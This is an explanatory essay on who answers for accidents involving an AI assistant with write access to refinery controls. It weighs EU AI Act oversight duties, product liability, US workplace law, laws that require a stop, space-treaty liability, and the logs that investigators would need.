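A refinery that asks its operators why they left the assistant on should be ready to question its managers and its vendor too. If a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority and ability, each party should answer for what it could control. The vendor controls the model version, the refinery controls the limits, training and staffing, and the supervisor may control whether the furnace stops. In practice, somebody who controlled very little can be blamed, or nobody is held accountable.

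### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nearest the controls of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, that person can take the blame even though she hardly controlled it, while the system and its makers keep their reputation. One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island accident.

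Accountability was less clear-cut in a later case, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software detected her about six seconds before the impact but did not brake in time. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had not designed that software to warn the safety driver. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the probable cause was the driver being distracted by her phone, but it also faulted Uber's oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

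The safety driver was partly responsible, because she had a working brake and was not watching the road. But it was Uber, not the driver, that had chosen to make one bored person the last safeguard.

The opposite failure occurs when everyone does a small part and nobody answers for the whole. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the problem of many hands and argue that AI agents make it worse, because the EU's AI Act assumes clearly separated roles. Perez lists six places where somebody can halt an agent: the model, its links to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. After an accident at the refinery, the model's developer could say it sold a general-purpose model, the vendor could say it followed the developer's documentation, and the refinery could say it followed the vendor's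 instructions.

Plants are also poorly equipped to dispute the vendor's explanation, because few have anyone who can inspect a model. Perez compares them with airlines, which do not build their aircraft but have maintenance engineers and flight data they can use to question the manufacturer.

### What the EU AI Act asks of each party

The AI Act gives duties to the provider, which is usually the vendor, and to the deployer, which is the operating organisation. It has no separate role for a shift supervisor.

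According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the vendor must supply a system that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it in a safe state. The vendor can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the plant to put in place. If the vendor instructs the plant to wire a stop button beside the boiler and the plant never does, the plant is mainly at fault.

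Article 14 covers overriding and disabling the system, but it does not give the overseer a right to change the system's configuration or restore an earlier version of the model.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported the problem if there was one, and notify the authorities, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. "As appropriate" probably allows a provider to give a plant two hours to reach fallback control before disabling the system.

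The European Commission's *Article 26* page states that the deployer, here the plant, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A plant whose operators have to phone a colleague before stopping the AI system would struggle to show that those operators have the necessary authority. The plant must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. It must report a serious incident to the provider immediately, then to the authorities. Before using the system at work, it must tell the affected workers and their representatives.

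These duties fit together less well than they seem to. Perez points out that the plant monitors the system against instructions the provider writes, and that the Act gives the plant no independent means of finding a risk. The overseer, the plant, the provider and the market surveillance authority each hold part of the power to halt the system. The authority, the only public body among them, cannot order anyone to press the stop button. The Act sets the order in which these parties inform one another but does not require any of them to confirm that the system has stopped. The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days at most, or within ten if somebody has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

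Responsibility can also pass to an organisation that does not fully control the system. A plant that substantially modifies a system takes over the vendor's duties as provider, even if the vendor still runs the model on its own servers. The vendor must then give the plant information and reasonable technical access. However, Perez notes that the Act requires this help for assessing compliance, not for stopping the system.

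### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* lists the same two dates for the deployer's duties.

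The duties generally do not apply to a system already in service on the relevant date until its design changes significantly, according to *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. If the heating plant starts using its boiler system in November 2027 and the vendor makes only small updates, the duties might not apply for years.

The furnace assistant may never be covered, because oil refining, unlike heat supply, is not on the Act's list of critical infrastructure. The 2026 amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. According to the amendment's introduction, a system fulfils a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not when it only optimizes performance or automates a task. SRD Rechtsanwälte adds that a system can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

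That exception matters for an assistant with write access, which could overheat a furnace even though its vendor sells it to save fuel. It would be unwise to let the vendor's description determine which duties apply, because the duties could then differ between two products that can do the same damage.

### Product liability and machinery

Compensation for injuries comes under other law, which applies whether or not a system is classed as high-risk. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

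A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Article 11 removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control. The directive counts a manufacturer as having control if it is able to supply updates. It could therefore be liable for a bad update, or for not fixing a dangerous fault when it could have sent an update. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to placing responsibility on whoever has control.

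The directive protects people rather than companies. A technician burned by a burst tube could claim from the vendor, but the refinery could not claim for damage to its furnace, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. The vendor would owe the technician full compensation even if the refinery was also at fault, though national law might let the vendor recover part of the money from the refinery.

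The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, would cover, for example, a robot that patrols the refinery looking for leaks. The manufacturer must design the robot's control system so that the robot stays within its defined task and area and people can correct it at all times. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where few of the Act's rules apply directly. The law's stated reason, quoted by Eurogip, a French body concerned with occupational risks, is to simplify the rules for machinery that uses AI. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte, the European Commission must carry the AI requirements over into machinery law with effect from 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until then, the robot's maker will mostly have to follow the Machinery Regulation's own rules.

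### The United States

The United States has no comparable federal statute dividing these duties. Workplace-safety law puts them on the employer, which must keep the workplace free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA can fine the refinery, but not the individual operator, for an accident. It probably could not fine a vendor whose staff never come to the site, even if the vendor's update caused the accident.

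An injured employee usually receives workers' compensation regardless of fault, and in return cannot sue the employer. The employee can usually still sue the maker of a defective product. The vendor may therefore be liable in a lawsuit even where OSHA has no authority over it, although American courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

Contracts decide most of the rest. Software vendors commonly cap their liability, often at one year's fees. If the refinery pays $300,000 a year and a burst tube costs it $50 million, the vendor would owe at most

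300,000 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.6%

of the loss. The vendor has a reasonable case for a cap, because it could not insure 40 refineries against losses of that size for such a fee, and each refinery can insure its own furnace. But the cap also leaves the vendor with little financial reason to test an update thoroughly. The refinery could ask for a much higher cap on damage from any change it had not approved.

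CISA's guidance is voluntary, though a court might use it to judge whether a refinery took reasonable care. The accord that six AI companies signed with the White House on 29 September 2026 recommends internal controls and audits. Perez notes that it contains nothing about halting a running system. California and New York require AI developers to report critical safety incidents, but their laws do not authorize anyone to interrupt a model.

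### Which AI laws require a stop

The United States is not unusual. Of the forty instruments that Perez surveyed, these are the seven with a binding requirement to stop a system or service:

| Instrument | What it requires or permits |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | People overseeing a high-risk system can stop it; the deployer must suspend a risky one; authorities can take it off the market |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
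| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers must respond to a serious incident, if necessary by suspending the system; an agency can also require suspension |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a company to end a breach of its safety duties |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) | Providers must stop illegal content; regulators can suspend the service |
| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat, and keep the records |
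| California AI Transparency Act | A provider must revoke the licence of a customer who removes the system's ability to label AI-made content |

Only the first three are aimed at a system in operation, so they are the most likely to matter to a plant. The others mainly concern services to the public or breaches of other duties. Korea's emergency shutdown seems weaker in practice than in the text of the law, because any central agency can request it and none is responsible for preparing for it. Perez doubts that it would work in an emergency. Vietnam's law divides the work most completely, because the companies must act and the state can act without waiting for them.

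For a refinery, the plant rules on shutdown, which the survey leaves out, are stricter than any of these.

### Who answers for a spacecraft

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments answer for their companies' activities in space. As Eurasia Review explains, Article VI makes each state internationally responsible for its national space activities and requires it to authorize and continuously supervise private ones. Article VII makes a state liable for damage that a space object causes to other states if it launched the object, procured the launch, or provided the territory or facility for it. Under Article VIII, the state that registers an object keeps jurisdiction and control over it and any crew.

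Under a separate convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight whether or not anyone was at fault. It must pay for damage to another state's spacecraft in orbit only if the damage was its fault or the fault of people for whom it is responsible.

If Autonomy-1, the AstroForge spacecraft that will have no receiver, hit a Japanese satellite, Japan would bring its claim against the United States, not the company, and would have to show fault. Because nobody could steer the spacecraft, the fault would have to lie in something done before launch, such as inadequate testing, leaving out the receiver or the government's approval of the flight.

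There is little precedent for such a claim. In 2009 a defunct Russian military satellite that nobody could command collided with a working satellite owned by the American company Iridium. Neither government is known to have made a formal claim.

Article VIII's "control" means legal authority and does not require a working radio link. Eurasia Review points out that the treaty does not require constant steering from Earth either, so a government could argue that it supervises Autonomy-1 by reviewing the design and watching the data. But supervision that cannot change anything after launch is hard to describe as continuing. The international Radio Regulations may cause AstroForge more immediate trouble, because they require that people can command a space station, which includes a satellite with a transmitter, to stop transmitting. The company may need an exception or have to add a small receiver.

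Eurasia Review proposes that licensing authorities ask for the same evidence from every mission whose software makes consequential decisions. Before launch, the company would declare which decisions the spacecraft may make, when each permission ends, how it has tested exceptions and what record the spacecraft will send back. A government could use these declarations to supervise the mission without prescribing its software.

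The International Space Station partners settled most questions of accountability in a 1998 agreement. Each partner registers its own modules and keeps jurisdiction over them, so Russia was accountable for Nauka's thrusters. The partners have also largely waived damage claims against one another, which makes it easier for engineers to admit a mistake.

### One accident with three causes

Suppose a refinery is processing a crude oil that its furnace should not heat above 370 °C. At 01:35 the assistant, which has write access, raises the furnace's target temperature to 378 °C. At 02:40 a tube bursts and burns a technician. The temperature record would look the same in each of the following cases.

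| | The developer's update | The operator's bypass | The supervisor's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the controller | 380 °C | 370 °C | 380 °C |
| 01:30 | | The operator bypasses the limit | |
| 01:33 | The vendor installs a new version with a wrong value for this crude | | |
| 01:35 | The assistant writes 378 °C | The assistant writes 378 °C | The assistant writes 378 °C |
| 02:00 | | | The operator asks to shut down; the supervisor refuses |
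| 02:40 | The tube bursts | The tube bursts | The tube bursts |

If the update caused the accident, the vendor should be held accountable first, since it alone chose the new value and when to install the update. In the EU, the technician could claim from the vendor under the new directive if the product was recent enough. In the United States, he would probably receive workers' compensation and might also sue the vendor.

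The vendor would reply that the refinery had left the controller's limit at 380 °C for a crude that needed 370 °C. That criticism is fair and could affect how the two companies share the cost. Engineers would run the old version on the readings from 01:35 to check that the update made a difference. They would also need the vendor's update notice, the contract and any change form to find out whether the refinery had agreed to the update.

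When the operator has bypassed the limit, her name is in the bypass log, and investigators could easily stop there without finding out why she did it, which they should do first. Perhaps a faulty thermometer had tripped the limit six times that week, and earlier shifts had bypassed it each time while their supervisors said nothing. The refinery would then have known about the fault and controlled the repair, so blaming her alone would make her a moral crumple zone. If she knew the limit was sound and bypassed it to finish a job early, she bears much more of the responsibility.

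American law has a similar test. An employer can defend itself against an OSHA citation by arguing that it could not have prevented an employee's misconduct. It must show that it had a rule, taught it, looked for violations and enforced it. The previous six months of bypass records could therefore matter more than the entry for that night. The vendor might also have to explain why the assistant requested 378 °C, because the bypass only removed the barrier that would have blocked the request.

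In the third version, the operator recognized the danger and asked for a shutdown 40 minutes before the tube burst. California's refinery rule might have let her order it herself, but this refinery's procedures required the supervisor's approval. The supervisor had the authority to shut the furnace down and chose to keep it running, so he should answer for the refusal. The managers should answer for the procedure, and for any pressure they put on him to avoid shutdowns. If Article 26 covered the plant, they would also have to explain how the operator had the authority it requires for an overseer when she needed permission for a shutdown.

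The refusal may still have been reasonable. If two instruments looked normal and the last three alarms had been false, a careful supervisor might have waited ten minutes. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that reviewers check whether people disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered the warning in writing. By that standard, "Two sensors normal, recheck at 02:10" is a defensible entry if somebody did recheck, while a refusal with no reason is much harder to defend.

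Whether the refusal caused the injury also depends on timing. If the tubes need 20 minutes to cool to a safe temperature after the fuel stops, a shutdown at 02:00 would have prevented the burst, but one at 02:30 would have been too late. Refusing at 02:30 would therefore be a bad decision but not the cause of the injury.

In a real accident, the vendor could send a bad update, the operator could already have bypassed the limit that would have caught it, and the supervisor could refuse to stop. In the EU, the technician could claim full compensation from the vendor, which would then argue with the refinery over how to split it. Dividing the blame equally would be hard to justify, because the vendor's fault could exist at 40 sites, while the other two were confined to one night shift.

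### The records that settle it

An investigator would need more than the temperature record, and different companies hold the other records.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Version, instructions and approvals | Vendor and refinery | Which configuration wrote the setpoint, and who accepted it |
| Commands sent to the controller | Refinery | Whether a person or the assistant changed the target |
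| Bypasses, with reasons and expiry times | Refinery | Who removed the limit, and whether this was routine |
| Alarms and screen displays | Refinery | What the operator could have known at 02:00 |
| Control-room calls and the shift log | Refinery | When she asked for a stop, and what the supervisor answered |

The vendor's and refinery's clocks must be synchronised to establish which version of the assistant wrote the new target. The vendor's log records the update at 01:33, and the refinery's log records the new target at 01:35. If the refinery's clock was five minutes fast, the assistant wrote the target at 01:30, three minutes before the update, so the new version was not responsible.

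Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, but the Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to sue. The logs could therefore be gone by the time a technician who spent a year recovering brings a claim. With a hosted assistant, the most useful logs may be in the vendor's cloud, outside the refinery's control, so the contract should require the vendor to preserve them from the moment either company reports an accident. OSHA's process-safety rule requires the employer to begin an investigation within 48 hours and keep the report for five years, but the report does not adequately replace the underlying data.

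The Machinery Regulation goes further for the machines it covers, requiring logs of interventions and of new safety-software versions to remain available for five years after each upload, and data on the safety software's decisions for one year. These records are meant to show regulators that the machine complies, so an injured worker may not have a right to see them. The Product Liability Directive may help the worker, because it lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the worker has presented a plausible claim. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. A manufacturer that deletes its logs early could therefore lose a case it might otherwise have won.

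Rosenbacke and colleagues want the decision record to name whoever overrides a warning and to protect the person who gave the warning. They caution that a record makes people answerable, but that people are accountable only if the explanation can lead to a correction, a repair or a penalty. At the refinery, the supervisor's refusal should go automatically to a safety manager who does not report to the head of production, even if the furnace is not damaged that night.

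If a lander crashes on the Moon after its AI system changes course, investigators have only what it transmitted beforehand. The lander should therefore transmit its decision record before each irreversible step, or at the same time if it cannot do so earlier. This record, only a few kilobytes in size, may be the only evidence a government has when another state asks who was at fault.
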